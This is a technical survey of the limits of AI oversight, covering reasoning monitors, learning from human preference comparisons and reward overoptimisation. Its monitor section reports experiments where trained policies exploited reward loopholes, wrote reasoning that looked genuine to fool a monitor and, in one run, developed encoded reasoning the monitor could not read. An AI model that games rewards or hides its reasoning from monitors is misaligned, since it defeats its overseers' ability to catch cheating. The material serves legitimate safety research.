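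Suppose the assistant from earlier chooses at random between Python and C, and separately chooses at random whether to store the test answers. Its reasoning names the language but doesn't mention the answers. The reasoning then carries 1 bit about the output and 0 bits about the cheating. It always matches the language of the code, but a monitor that reads it still has to guess whether the assistant cheated.

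Some attributes of the output are also determined only after the reasoning ends. Anwar and colleagues describe a case where the reasoning lays out a correct recursive algorithm, but the code crashes because it copies a large matrix at every step. An ideal monitor would catch this from the output but might miss it from the reasoning alone. An ideal monitor that reads the output is always at least as accurate as one that reads only the reasoning.

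For a real monitor, the reasoning may hold more usable information than the output, even though it holds less mutual information, because it spells out what a limited monitor could not extract from the code. Anwar and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which monitors did better with the reasoning. They prove that this must happen if the reasoning's advantage in usable information exceeds the two monitors' combined shortfall from the best rules in their family.

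### Information gap and elicitation error

A real monitor has only approximations of what the ideal monitor knows. Anwar and colleagues write π(O | X, Z) for the policy's true probabilities and q(O | X, Z) for the monitor's expectation of what the policy will write. They write g(Y | X, O) for the correct judgement of an output and v(Y | X, O) for the monitor's judgement. The monitor's accuracy falls short of the ideal by at most √(2ε), where

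ε ≤ average of D(π(O | X, Z) ‖ q(O | X, Z)) + average of D(g(Y | X, O) ‖ v(Y | X, O))

The information gap is the divergence between π and q, which arises when the monitor wrongly predicts what the policy will do. The elicitation error is the divergence between g and v, which arises when the monitor misjudges an output even if it predicts that output exactly.

Suppose the assistant's reasoning contains the line "same approach as last time", and last time the assistant stored the test answers. A monitor that has no information about the assistant's habits predicts an ordinary program, which is an information gap. Another monitor correctly predicts stored answers but classifies them as a legitimate way to save time, which is an elicitation error. If each kind of error averages 0.01 nats, the bound allows accuracy to fall by up to 20 points.

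The two errors add because the divergence between two joint forecasts of the output and verdict splits into exactly these two parts. Keeping only the verdict can't increase this divergence, by another form of the data-processing inequality. The formula is therefore an upper limit, and the real loss may be much smaller.

Using the policy as its own monitor removes the information gap, because q then equals π and the divergence between them is zero. Anwar and colleagues use this to explain an earlier finding that a model trained to write encoded reasoning was best monitored by itself. The elicitation error remains, since a model can predict exactly what it will write and still fail to count it as cheating. The policy may therefore be a less accurate monitor than another model if its judgement v is worse.

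Fitting the monitor to samples of the policy's reasoning and outputs reduces the information gap, while a larger monitor, more computing time or better instructions can reduce the elicitation error. Anwar and colleagues expect elicitation error to dominate for now, because current models are poor at encoding their reasoning. They also cite monitors that accepted misleading justifications or obeyed instructions planted in the text. Their expectation is reasonable, but they did not measure the two errors separately.

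### What happened to monitors during training

Anwar and colleagues trained policies on three tasks, each with a loophole that gave full reward to bad work:

- **Coding:** the reward came from two visible tests, and a hidden third test checked for a general solution.
- **Maths:** the reward checker accepted any negative number as well as the correct answer.
- **Formalisation:** the policy translated theorems into Lean 4, a language for computer-checked mathematics. The reward only required the translation to compile, so an empty statement could pass.

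The policies had 7 billion parameters, and the monitor was a fixed model of the same size that read the prompt and the policy's reasoning and decided whether the policy was cheating. The researchers made the loophole easy to find in the coding and maths tasks by briefly training the policies on cheating examples and putting hints in the prompt, so the results don't show how often a policy would find it unaided.

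They compared several rewards. One used the flawed task reward alone, and another added a bonus whenever the monitor found no cheating. A third also added a "link" bonus, which was larger when an output was more probable given its own reasoning than it was on average given the reasoning from all 16 attempts at the same prompt. This bonus estimates I(O; Z | X) and needs no labels for cheating. The table gives averages over the last 100 training steps.

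| Task and reward | Exploited the loophole | Genuinely correct | Monitor right | Best constant guess right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding: task only | 96% | 3% | 92% | 96% |
| Coding: task + monitor | 72% | 25% | 28% | 72% |
| Coding: task + monitor + link | 12% | 71% | 89% | 88% |
| Maths: task only | 99% | 1% | 32% | 99% |
| Maths: task + monitor | 97% | 1% | 6% | 97% |
| Maths: task + monitor + link | 1% | 19% | 94% | 99% |
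| Formalisation: task only | 85% | 14% | 16% | 85% |
| Formalisation: task + monitor | 98% | 1% | 1% | 98% |
| Formalisation: task + monitor + link | 26% | 23% | 51% | 74% |

In maths and formalisation, the monitor lost most of its accuracy even when the policy got no reward for passing it. The policies wrote reasoning that looked genuine, then gave an output that used the loophole. Rewarding the policy for passing the monitor made the monitor less accurate in all three tasks. In the coding task, cheating fell for about 400 steps, then returned once the policy had learned to write reasoning that passed the monitor. The policy and the monitor started from the same model in the coding and maths tasks, so a difference in size doesn't explain the monitor's failures there.

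The link bonus sharply reduced cheating in all three tasks. A replication of the formalisation task with Gemma-4-12B-IT, a model from a different family, gave similar results. The final cheating rate was 83% with the task reward alone, 98% with the monitor bonus and 18% with both bonuses. But the policy trained with the link bonus got only 19% of maths answers correct, compared with 24% for a policy trained on a reward without the loophole.

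The monitor accuracies are weaker evidence than they look. The last column, calculated from the cheating rate, shows the accuracy of giving the same verdict every time. The monitor beats this in only one of the nine rows, by about one point. As with rare faults, a monitor can be informative and still lose to a constant guess, so it may still have learned something from the reasoning. But the accuracies don't show an uplift, which is what the theory limits. The fall in cheating is better evidence for the link bonus.

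A fourth experiment produced a nearly pure information gap. A policy with 3 billion parameters had to solve simple equations, and it earned a bonus when a 7-billion-parameter monitor wrongly predicted that the policy's answer would be incorrect. Without the link bonus, the policy got almost 60% of its answers right while the monitor rejected nearly all of its reasoning, mainly because the policy left steps out.

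In one of five runs with the link bonus, the policy stopped trying to mislead the monitor and wrote clear reasoning. In three others it partly misled the monitor, and in the fifth it developed encoded reasoning that the monitor couldn't follow. The fifth run had by far the highest estimate of information between reasoning and output, because the estimate uses the policy's own probabilities. The policy also got far fewer equations right in that run. So reasoning can be highly informative for the policy while a monitor more than twice its size can use almost none of it. Anwar and colleagues suggest calculating the bonus with another model's probabilities instead, but they did not test this.

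### A scorer that doesn't know whose work it is judging

A scorer can also lack a fact that lies outside the text, namely which model wrote it. Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *V0*, deal with a related problem. They predict whether a policy will solve a prompt before it writes anything, which helps developers decide how many attempts to spend on each prompt. Let Y be success and C a record of the policy's past successes and failures. A fixed reward model that receives the prompt but not the record misses

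I(Y; X, C) − I(Y; X) = I(Y; C | X)

This conditional-information gap is zero only if the record adds no information once the prompt is known. Suppose two policies are equally likely to receive a prompt, and one solves it 90% of the time and the other 10%. If the scorer doesn't know which policy received the prompt, the chance of success is 50%, which is 1 bit of uncertainty. Knowing the policy would reduce the uncertainty to 0.469 bits, so a scorer of any size misses 0.531 bits without that information.

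If a scorer could judge every finished output perfectly, knowing which policy produced it would add nothing, because the prompt and output determine the quality. The policy's identity does matter when the scorer makes mistakes. For example, suppose a verifier passes 90% of correct answers and 30% of wrong ones. An answer that passes is 96% likely to be correct if the policy is right 90% of the time, but only 25% likely if the policy is right 10% of the time. A fixed verifier gives the answer the same mark in both cases.

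Which model wrote the output also matters when the scorer has only part of it. Zhang and colleagues compare models with 1.5 billion and 4 billion parameters on a problem about complex numbers. The two solutions begin almost identically and correctly reduce the problem to a line and a circle. The larger model then finds the shortest distance by geometry, while the smaller one switches to trigonometry and makes errors. A scorer that stops at the shared opening has to rate both attempts alike, even though only the larger model goes on to solve the problem.

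The paper that introduced V0, a predictor that reads a prompt and 256 of a policy's past results, compared it with a 72-billion-parameter reward model. The test used policies in training from three model families. V0 ranked a prompt that the policy solves above one that it doesn't 88% to 91% of the time, compared with 54% to 69% for the reward model and 50% for guessing. The reward model was at a disadvantage because it scored only the prompt, without an answer. V0's score fell to about 70% on prompts that had never appeared in its training. With 32 past results instead of 256, it was barely above chance.

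Zhang and colleagues prove that if policies differ in ability, a predictor that knows which policy it is judging can lower its error by relying on the policy's general ability and ignoring the prompt. They counter this by also training V0, their predictor, to rank different prompts for the same policy, where knowing its general ability doesn't help. An overseer who tells a verifier which model wrote an answer should expect training to encourage similar shortcuts. Withholding that information also causes a problem, because the policy changes throughout training and the same score can come to mean something different.

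### What nobody has measured

Nobody can compute the information gap or the elicitation error exactly for a frontier model. The information gap depends on the probability of every output the policy could write, and there are too many to list. We could estimate it by sampling outputs and comparing the probabilities that the policy and the monitor give them, but a language-model monitor normally returns a verdict without first forecasting the output, so it has no separate q and v to inspect. The elicitation error also requires g, the correct judgement of each output, which is what the overseer was trying to obtain. In the formalisation task, Anwar and colleagues had to use another language model as the judge.

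The mutual information estimates don't fill this gap. They can't be used in the accuracy bound because they concern the whole output rather than the attribute, and they are averages per unit of output length. Some estimates in the maths task were negative, which true mutual information never is. With 16 attempts per prompt, an estimate of this type also can't exceed log 16, about 2.8 nats, however strong the real link is.

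Usable information is easier to estimate, but only from below. Xu and colleagues prove that for simple families of rules, the error shrinks as the number of examples grows. For large language models, Frey and Ethayarajh acknowledge that training isn't guaranteed to find the best rule in the family. So if the overseer knows how common a yes/no fault is, the information measured for a trained scorer on fresh examples is, apart from sampling error, a lower bound on what its family can extract. A low figure could mean that no scorer of that size can detect the fault, or that this one needed better training.

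## How much can a learned reward model know about what people want?

A learned reward model can interpret a policy's outputs perfectly and still mislead an overseer if its scores don't reflect what people want. It learns what people want mainly from comparisons between outputs, so the information in those comparisons matters as much as the size of the model.

### How comparisons become scores

Recall that under the Bradley–Terry model a person prefers answer y₁ to answer y₂ with probability σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)). To fit the reward model r, developers take each recorded comparison, call the chosen answer y⁺ and the rejected one y⁻, and adjust r to minimise

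L(r) = average of −log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻))

Each comparison pushes the chosen answer's score up and the rejected answer's score down. The strength of the push equals the probability that the model gave to the opposite choice, so a choice that the model predicted with 95% probability gives a push of only 0.05. If 73 of 100 raters prefer answer A to answer B, the pushes balance when the model predicts 73%, at a score gap of ln(73/27), or about 1.

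Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) prove in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* that minimising the loss L amounts to minimising the average KL divergence between the true share of people who prefer each answer and the share the model predicts. If some set of scores reproduces every share, a flexible enough model with enough data will find it. If no such set exists, the model gives the closest approximation, and pairs that appear more often in the data count for more.

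### A comparison carries at most one bit

A comparison between two responses, like a pass/fail mark, carries at most 1 bit of information. It carries the full bit only if both results were equally likely beforehand and the rater never makes a mistake. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) estimates that raters give the wrong label 5% to 20% of the time. A comparison carries at most 0.71 bits at a 5% error rate, 0.28 bits at 20%, and none at 50%.

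Random mistakes in the training labels do limited damage because they average out. In *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), randomly corrupting 25% of the labels lowered a reward model's accuracy only from 84.3% to 80.4% on RewardBench, which tests whether reward models prefer the better of two answers. But real mistakes are not spread evenly. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) notes that raters disagree more on complex or ambiguous prompts, which are also the prompts where an overseer most needs a good reward model.

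Comparisons also hide differences between people. Suppose half of a population ranks three answers A, B, C and the other half ranks them C, B, A. In a second population, all six possible rankings are equally common. If each person judges only one pair, every pair splits 50–50 in both populations, and a reward model gives all three answers the same score. But nobody in the first population puts B first, and a third of the second population does. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) cites a proof that when raters differ, pairwise choices cannot identify the mix of preferences, and rankings of three or more answers are needed.

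### Why a random-looking label may carry no information

A 50–50 split looks like the most informative result, since the label then has a full bit of entropy. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, a single-author preprint, shows why it may not be. Let Δ be the score gap between two answers that a rater would see after considering everything relevant. A rater with limited attention chooses the first answer with probability

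q = σ(η + βΔ)

The attention multiplier β, which is never negative, determines how strongly the considered gap affects the choice. The default η covers influences that would affect the choice even if the answers were equally good, such as their order or format. The usual Bradley–Terry model assumes η = 0 and β = 1 for every comparison.

Suppose one of two programs has a serious security hole, and raters who skim the code split evenly between them. A Bradley–Terry reward model trained on their choices gives the programs equal scores, as it would if they were equally good. In Xing's terms, a comparison can be hard because the difference is hidden, as it is here, or because the programs are close.

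For a small β, the information that a label carries about Δ is approximately

I(Δ; label) ≈ ½ · σ(η)(1 − σ(η)) · β² · Var(Δ) nats

so halving attention cuts the information to about a quarter. The table assumes no default and a gap of either +2 or −2, each equally likely. The last column applies Xing's lower bound on the number of independent labels needed to name the better answer with at most a 5% chance of error.

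| Attention β | Raters who choose the better answer | Entropy of one label | Information about which is better | Labels needed, at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88% | 1 bit | 0.47 bits | 2 |
| 0.5 | 73% | 1 bit | 0.16 bits | 4 |
| 0.1 | 55% | 1 bit | 0.007 bits | 82 |
| 0.01 | 50.5% | 1 bit | 0.00007 bits | 8,101 |
| 0 | 50% | 1 bit | 0 bits | no number is enough |

For a gap of size δ and a permitted error rate α, the bound is

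n ≥ 2(1 − 2α)² / (βδ · tanh(βδ/2))

The denominator is the KL divergence between the label's distributions when the first answer is better and when the second is. This divergence adds up over independent labels, and by Pinsker's inequality the total limits how well anyone can tell the two cases apart. When βδ is small, a tenfold drop in attention requires a hundredfold increase in labels. The true requirement is higher than this bound. At β = 0.1, the bound is 82 labels, but a majority vote, the best possible rule here, needs about 270.

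### The rank-one information matrix

These numbers assume that the developer knows β. To see what happens otherwise, Xing uses Fisher information, which measures how sharply the probability of a label responds to a small change in an unknown quantity. With two unknowns, Δ and β, it forms a matrix with two rows:

| | Δ | β |
|---|---|---|
| **Δ** | q(1 − q)β² | q(1 − q)βΔ |
| **β** | q(1 − q)βΔ | q(1 − q)Δ² |

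The second row is the first row multiplied by Δ/β, so the matrix has rank one. Labels on a pair therefore give information only about the product βΔ, not about β and Δ separately. A gap of 2 with attention 0.1 and a gap of 0.2 with attention 1 both lead 55% of raters to choose the better answer. With a million labels, we could estimate the 55% precisely but still not tell which case produced it.

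If the default is unknown, raters' choices may not even show which answer is better. For example, if β is 0.1 and the first answer is worse by 2 points but has a default of 0.5 because of its confident tone, 57% of raters choose it. Xing proves that if every pair may have its own default, any set of scores fits any set of choice shares. Real biases probably vary less freely than that. If raters simply favour longer answers, for instance, developers can vary the length and estimate the effect. When the defaults are zero and attention is above zero, the majority favours the better answer in every pair.

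Measurements other than the label can help separate the two kinds of hard comparison. Xing reanalysed an experiment in which 25 people made 31,854 choices about which of two rotated bars was closer to a target angle. A choice carried 0.33 bits about which bar was closer and 0.0001 bits about the size of the difference. Response time carried 0.035 bits about the size, since people averaged 2.2 seconds on ties and 1.4 seconds on the largest differences. The effect of the difference on choices varied sixfold between participants. These figures come from a visual task with known answers, so they may not carry over to judgements of AI outputs.

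### When every majority is right and the ranking is wrong

If raters pay more attention to some pairs than others, the fit can be wrong even if most raters choose correctly every time. In one of Xing's examples, answer A is better than B, and B is better than C. Raters easily see that B beats C but barely notice A's advantages. The last column gives the exact Bradley–Terry fit for one version of the example.

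| Pair | Raters who choose the better answer | Share that the fitted model predicts |
|---|---|---|
| A against B | 60% | 47% |
| A against C | 60% | 73% |
| B against C | 88% | 75% |

The fitted scores are about 0.98 for A, 1.11 for B and 0 for C, so the reward model ranks B first. B's large win over C raises its score, and A's modest win over B doesn't offset that. More labels would only reduce the uncertainty in the fitted scores, leaving the order wrong.

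Log-odds, the logarithm of the odds that raters choose one answer over another, provide a test for this problem. Under Bradley–Terry, the log-odds between two answers equal the gap between their scores, so they must add up to zero around any cycle. Here they are 0.4 from A to B, 2 from B to C and −0.4 from C back to A. They add up to 2, so no set of scores can reproduce the choices.

Xing looked for such cycles in votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two language models. Dropping ties and rarely compared pairs left 15,001 votes on 74 pairs of models. Cycles accounted for 4.2% of the variation in the log-odds, against 2.5% expected from sampling noise, and chance would produce a result this large less than 1% of the time. But the best set of scores lost only 0.0034 bits per vote, and some of that loss was noise. The evidence for cycles was also weaker when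 ties counted as half a win for each model. The votes pool many people and prompts, which can produce cycles even if nobody's attention lapses.

The result suggests that a single score per model summarises these votes well, but not that the scores match what people would want on reflection. If raters reward a confident tone by the same amount in every comparison, the bias adds a fixed bonus to each confident answer's score. The log-odds still add up to zero around every cycle, so the test does not detect the bias.

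### The Alignment Bottleneck

In *The Alignment Bottleneck*, also a single-author preprint, Cao (2025) asks how much error must remain in any system that learns from human feedback. Cao describes a chain, U → H → Y, where U is what the person truly wants, H is the judgement they form, and Y is the feedback they give, all within a publicly known context S such as the prompt. For example, a user may want a medical answer that is accurate, cautious and readable (U), judge the second of two answers to be better (H), and click on it (Y).

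Cognitive capacity is the most information that H can contain about U, and articulation capacity is the most that the feedback Y can carry about H. By the data-processing inequality, Y can carry no more information about U than the smaller of these two capacities. Cao averages that smaller value over contexts to get the total capacity C. The click in the example has two possible values, so C is at most 1 bit.

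Cao then applies Fano's inequality, which limits how often anyone can identify one of several possibilities from limited information. In bits, the floor is

R ≥ (ε + Δ) · (1 − (C + 1) / log₂ M), or zero if the right side is negative

Here R is the risk, the average loss on a scale from 0 to 1, and M is the number of equally likely targets, each a different thing the person might want. Each target has a matching action with a loss of at most ε. Actions that match other targets have a loss of at least ε + Δ. Δ is now the margin in loss between right and wrong actions, no longer a score gap.

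Suppose there are 1,024 separable targets, the capacity is 3 bits, the right action costs nothing (ε = 0) and any wrong one costs 1 (Δ = 1). Then

R ≥ 1 − (3 + 1)/10 = 0.6

The system must be wrong at least 60% of the time. This bound is nearly exact for a rater who names the right target 40% of the time and a random wrong one otherwise, because such feedback carries about 3 bits of information. Reducing the error rate to 10% would take at least 8 bits.

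Cao pairs the floor with a ceiling from PAC-Bayes theory, which bounds how much worse a trained model can do on new data than on its training data. With probability at least 1 − δ,

average true risk ≤ average training loss + √((D(P ‖ Q) + ln(1/δ)) / (2m))

Q is a probability distribution over model parameters that the developer fixes before seeing the data, P is the distribution after training, m is the number of labels, and δ is the permitted chance that the bound fails. The further training moves the parameters from Q, the more labels the developer needs to trust the training loss. With 10,000 labels, a divergence of 100 nats and δ = 0.05, the square root is about 0.07.

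To connect the ceiling to human capacity, Cao proves that the average divergence D(P ‖ Q) is at most

m·C + m·I(U; S) + ρ + D(p(θ) ‖ Q)

The second term contains the information that the context gives about the target. The third term, ρ, limits how much information the trained parameters hold about the particular dataset beyond the targets. The last term measures how far the average outcome of training, p(θ), is from Q.

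This link is too loose to be useful at 3 bits. Capacity enters as m·C, so the m cancels inside the square root and leaves √(C/2). Three bits are 2.08 nats, which gives 1.02, and the risk can never exceed 1 anyway. The capacity version of the ceiling therefore excludes nothing in the worked case, although the floor excludes any risk below 0.6. The original ceiling, which uses the actual divergence, can still be informative.

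### Can more labels cross the floor?

Cao concludes that collecting more labels cannot take a system below the floor if capacity and the number of targets stay the same. The formula for the floor does contain no m, but that is because the theorem has the system identify one target from one feedback signal. In the ceiling, too, each label comes with a new target, so a new label gives no information about earlier ones.

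Suppose that n people independently give feedback about the same target. Together their signals can carry up to n·C bits, so the floor becomes 1 − (3n + 1)/10. The table compares this floor with the error from taking the most common answer, breaking ties at random, when each rater is right 40% of the time as above.

| Independent signals about one target | Floor | Error of the most common answer |
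|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 60% |
| 2 | 30% | 60% |
| 3 | 0% | 50% |
| 5 | 0% | 29% |
| 10 | 0% | 4% |

So repeated independent feedback does get below the floor, because random wrong answers rarely agree. Xing's version of the theorem accounts for this by replacing C with a sum of the information limits of all the labels.

Gaikwad (2025), in the single-author working paper *Murphy's Laws of AI Alignment*, also finds a floor on loss, which shrinks exponentially with the number of queries. In the paper's setup, feedback is informative on only a fraction of prompts, where it leans slightly towards one answer or the other, depending on which of two possible worlds is the real one. If 5% of prompts are informative and the split on them is 60–40, about 1,140 queries cut the floor to 1% of its starting value. The proof needs the labels to lean in opposite directions in the two worlds. But as Gaikwad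 defines the worlds, both the better answer and whether raters tend to prefer it change between them. With two possible answers, the labels then have the same distribution in both worlds, so no number of queries can tell the worlds apart.

The same thing can happen in practice, and Cao's conclusion holds when it does. If one person forms a single judgement and reports it a hundred times, the reports together carry no more information about the target than the judgement does. Different people can also miss the same distinctions. If the 1,024 targets fall into 512 pairs that no rater can tell apart, the error stays at 50% or more with any number of raters.

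Most training data lies between the two extremes. Each prompt raises its own question, but a preference for honest answers applies to thousands of prompts, so comparisons on all of them provide evidence about it. A preference that matters only on one rare kind of prompt gets few labels, so it is closer to the one-signal floor.

Nobody has measured how many bits a person's judgement of an AI output carries about what that person wants, and Cao lists this measurement as future work. The number of separable targets is also unknown. The 60% figure therefore illustrates the formula and isn't an estimate for any real system.

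### Human-Bounded Intelligence

*Human Supervision as an Information Bottleneck* (Rodriguez Dominguez, 2026), another single-author preprint, makes a broader claim, which it calls Human-Bounded Intelligence: a system whose information about its task comes only from human signals will always fall short of the best possible performance by some fixed amount, even with unlimited data and computing power. The paper attributes the shortfall to random errors, systematic biases and distinctions that human labels can't express.

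The main theorem rests on three assumptions:

- All the information about the target reaches the system through people.
- Training finds the best fit to the human signal.
- Every best fit to the human signal falls short of the true optimum by at least some positive amount γ.

According to the theorem, the system falls short by at least γ. The argument is valid, but its third assumption already contains this conclusion, so the theorem doesn't show whether γ is positive for a given kind of feedback. With purely random errors, γ can be zero. For example, if raters choose the better answer 80% of the time on every pair, the best fit to their choices still scores the better answer higher in each pair.

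Rodriguez Dominguez also derives floors in six mathematical frameworks, and the one for RLHF is wrong as stated. It rests on the claim that any bias that varies between policies makes the policy humans rate highest worse than the truly best one. But if raters see every difference between policies as twice its real size, their bias varies between policies and they still rank the best policy first.

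The experiments add little support. On real preference data, reward models trained on human labels alone chose the preferred answer only 35% to 46% of the time, which is worse than guessing, so the problem is more likely in the set-up than in human feedback. Accuracy was also still rising for most models as the data grew to 16,000 pairs. On school maths problems, a reward model trained on human preferences chose the correct solution 69.6% of the time. Adding a check against the known answer raised this to 100%, which was certain in advance because the check identifies the correct solution.

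The preprints by Cao, Xing and Rodriguez Dominguez all treat feedback as a channel between what people want and what a system learns, and they agree that processing can't restore information lost in the channel. They differ on whether more feedback through the same channel helps.

| Preprint | What limits learning | Effect of more labels |
|---|---|---|
| Cao | Capacity of one feedback signal | None on the floor, which assumes one signal per target |
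| Xing | Total information over all labels | Helps if raters notice the difference and their defaults are known |
| Rodriguez Dominguez | A gap between the human signal and the true target | None once the system fits the signal perfectly |

The most contested premise is that human feedback is the only source of information. Even without a rater, running a program gives evidence about whether it works, and Rodriguez Dominguez accepts that a good enough outside signal removes the floor. Developers also usually build reward models from language models that have already learned a great deal from text about what people like and dislike. If that knowledge narrows the 1,024 targets to 16 equally likely ones, only 4 bits of uncertainty remain. The same 3 bits of feedback then give a floor of 1 − 4/4 = 0.

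## How far can a policy be optimised against a proxy before real quality falls?

A reward model trained on limited feedback gives some bad answers high scores. Optimising a policy against it makes both these bad answers and good ones more common. At some point the damage from the bad answers can outweigh the benefit from the good ones, and overoptimisation begins.

### The rise and fall of the gold reward

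Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured this in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), using a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the gold reward, a stand-in for real quality. This model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, marking the answer with the higher gold score as the better one. The team trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90% of the labels and kept the rest for testing.

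They then optimised a policy against each proxy in two ways. One was reinforcement learning. The other was best-of-n sampling, in which the policy writes n answers and the proxy picks the one with the highest score. Best-of-n leaves the policy's parameters alone but changes the distribution of the answers that users get. Its KL divergence from the starting policy is

K = ln n − (n − 1)/n nats

so best-of-16 uses 1.8 nats and best-of-4,096 uses 7.3. Gao and colleagues wrote their results in terms of d = √K. If R is the gain in gold reward over the starting policy, the curves that fitted best were

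best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β ln d)

The constants α and β differ between set-ups. Roughly, α measures how fast the gold reward rises at first, and β how fast the scorer's errors reduce that gain. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at d = α/β. Since d is the square root of the divergence, the gain disappears at four times the divergence where it peaked, so a peak at 2 nats means no gain is left at 8. The reinforcement-learning curve peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1). Gao and colleagues don't trust it for very small d, where its slope becomes infinite.

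Both formulas were fitted to data rather than derived from theory. But the team chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000 (about 6 nats) before running the experiment up to n = 60,000 (about 10 nats), and the formula predicted the new results well.

The smooth curves are averages over many prompts, and single prompts can look very different. In one example, a proxy with 12 million parameters scored answers to the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Of 10 answers, the one with the highest proxy score was "A sponge", with a gold score of 0.48. Of 100, it was a description of a tornado, which raised the proxy score from 0.23 to 0.90 but lowered the gold score to −0.34. Of 30,000, it was a remark about potholes, with a gold score of 0.55.

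### Bigger scorers, more data, bigger policies

Larger proxy reward models had a smaller β, so the gold reward peaked later and higher. More training data also helped, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. Below that, proxies of every size were barely better than chance. Training a proxy on the same 2,000 comparisons four times made no difference, whereas training it on 8,000 different comparisons helped a lot. The previous section would lead us to expect this, since repeating a label adds no information.

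More surprisingly, a larger policy did not exploit the scorer any sooner in this experiment. A policy with 6 billion parameters started from a higher gold reward than one with 1.2 billion and gained less from optimisation, but gold reward peaked at almost the same divergence for both, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was nearly the same. This is weak evidence about today's models. Gao and colleagues tested only two sizes, and they warned that their policies were too weak to manipulate a scorer deliberately and that the curves might break down once policies could.

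Reinforcement learning used far more divergence than best-of-n for the same gain, so a divergence budget that is safe for one method is a poor guide to what is safe for the other. Adding a KL penalty to the training objective didn't improve the gold reward at any given divergence; it only made training stop earlier. The team suspected that this result depends on the training settings.

Gao and colleagues also used their formula to estimate the benefit of retraining the reward model on fresh feedback as the policy changes, though they did not test the estimate. If k rounds of retraining split the distance d equally, and α and β stay the same, the gold reward is βd ln k higher than without retraining. At the distance where gold reward peaks without retraining, four rounds would multiply the gain in gold reward by about 2.4.

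### Training without a separate reward model

Some developers skip the reward model. In direct preference optimisation (DPO), the policy's own probabilities play that role. The implicit reward of an answer is

r(x, y) = τ ln(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x))

and training fits it to the comparisons with the same Bradley–Terry loss that a reward model uses. One might hope that a policy with no separate scorer has nothing to exploit.

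*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) still found the same rise and fall in quality. The study trained policies with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using DPO, IPO and SLiC with seven strengths of KL penalty. The gold reward was the rate at which GPT-4 preferred a policy's summaries to those in the dataset. This win rate rose and then fell as KL divergence increased. Policies with loose penalties often did best after only a quarter of one pass through the data. The 1-billion-parameter policy overoptimised almost immediately, while the largest policy trained with IPO showed little or no decline.

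Gao's reinforcement-learning formula fitted these win rates with half the error of a quadratic curve in K. Gao's best-of-n formula, a quadratic in d, fitted them about as well, so the data don't favour either of Gao's two formulas.

Rafailov and colleagues explain the decline with a small example. Suppose the starting policy is equally likely to give each of three possible answers, A, B and C. The data contain two comparisons of A and B, and raters preferred A in one and B in the other. The loss depends only on the ratio between the probabilities of A and B, and it is lowest when they are equal. A policy that splits its answers evenly between A and B therefore minimises the loss, but so does one that gives A and B 1% each and C 98%, even though nobody rated C. Real datasets cover a tiny fraction of the possible answers, so the loss leaves the probabilities of far more answers unconstrained.

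An overseer probably can't detect the decline by checking how often the implicit reward agrees with human preferences. For DPO and SLiC, this accuracy had little or no relation to the quality of the summaries. For IPO there was a weak relation, but it disappeared among policies of the same size.

### The most that a divergence budget can buy

Both of Gao's curves are functions of the square root of the divergence. The square root has a mathematical justification that applies to any scorer, including a perfect one.

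Suppose the gold reward R of the starting policy's answers has a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. (This σ is a number, not the logistic function of earlier sections.) Let Δ be the optimised policy's average gold reward minus μ. The derivation uses the entropy inequality, which holds for any distributions P and Q and any function f:

E_P[f] ≤ D(P ‖ Q) + ln E_Q[e^f]

Here E_P means the average under P. To prove the inequality, we multiply each probability in Q by e^f and rescale so that they add up to 1, which gives a new distribution Q_f. Then D(P ‖ Q_f) = D(P ‖ Q) − E_P[f] + ln E_Q[e^f]. The inequality follows because a divergence is never negative.

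Now let Q be the starting policy, P the optimised policy, and f = t(R − μ) for some positive number t. The left side becomes tΔ. The divergence is at most K, the budget. For a normal distribution the last term equals t²σ²/2. Dividing everything by t gives

Δ ≤ K/t + tσ²/2

This holds for every positive t, so we can choose the one that makes the right side smallest, t = √(2K)/σ. The two terms are then equal, and

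Δ ≤ σ√(2K)

A divergence budget of K nats allows the gold reward R to rise by at most σ√(2K). The limit is 2σ at 2 nats and 4σ at 8 nats, so doubling the gain takes four times the divergence. A policy optimised directly on the gold reward would reach the limit exactly by multiplying each answer's probability by a factor proportional to e^(tR). By the same argument applied to −R, the gold reward can't fall by more than σ√(2K), but the bound doesn't give the divergence at which overoptimisation starts.

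*Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) gives this derivation and traces the square root to 2016 work by Daniel Russo and James Zou on bias in data analysis. Russo and Zou considered an analyst who looks at many results and then chooses one to report. The reported result tends to overstate the truth, because the analyst is more likely to choose a result inflated by chance. They proved that the average overstatement is at most σ√(2I), where σ describes the noise in each result and I is the mutual information between the data and the analyst's choice.

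The same bound applies to best-of-n sampling, which picks the highest-scoring of n answers. I is then at most ln n, so if the scorer's errors are normal with standard deviation σ, the winning score overstates the answer's quality by at most σ√(2 ln n) on average. The possible overstatement grows as the choice depends more on the scores.

### How much feedback a budget needs

The limit σ√(2K) increases without bound as the budget K grows. A scorer trained on limited feedback can't keep distinguishing better and better answers, so a second limit must apply at some point. Aouad and colleagues found a formula that combines both limits.

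In their mathematical model, every possible response has its own gold reward, drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. Each prompt makes any given response a candidate answer with probability p. A small p means that comparisons made for one prompt rarely help with another. The training data consist of M comparisons between pairs of responses, and whoever picks the pairs knows neither the rewards nor the future prompts. The starting policy chooses among the candidates without any information about rewards. The optimised policy sees all M labels and may use them in any way it likes, as long as it stays within the divergence budget K. Aouad and colleagues prove that

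Δ ≤ σ√(2 min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)})

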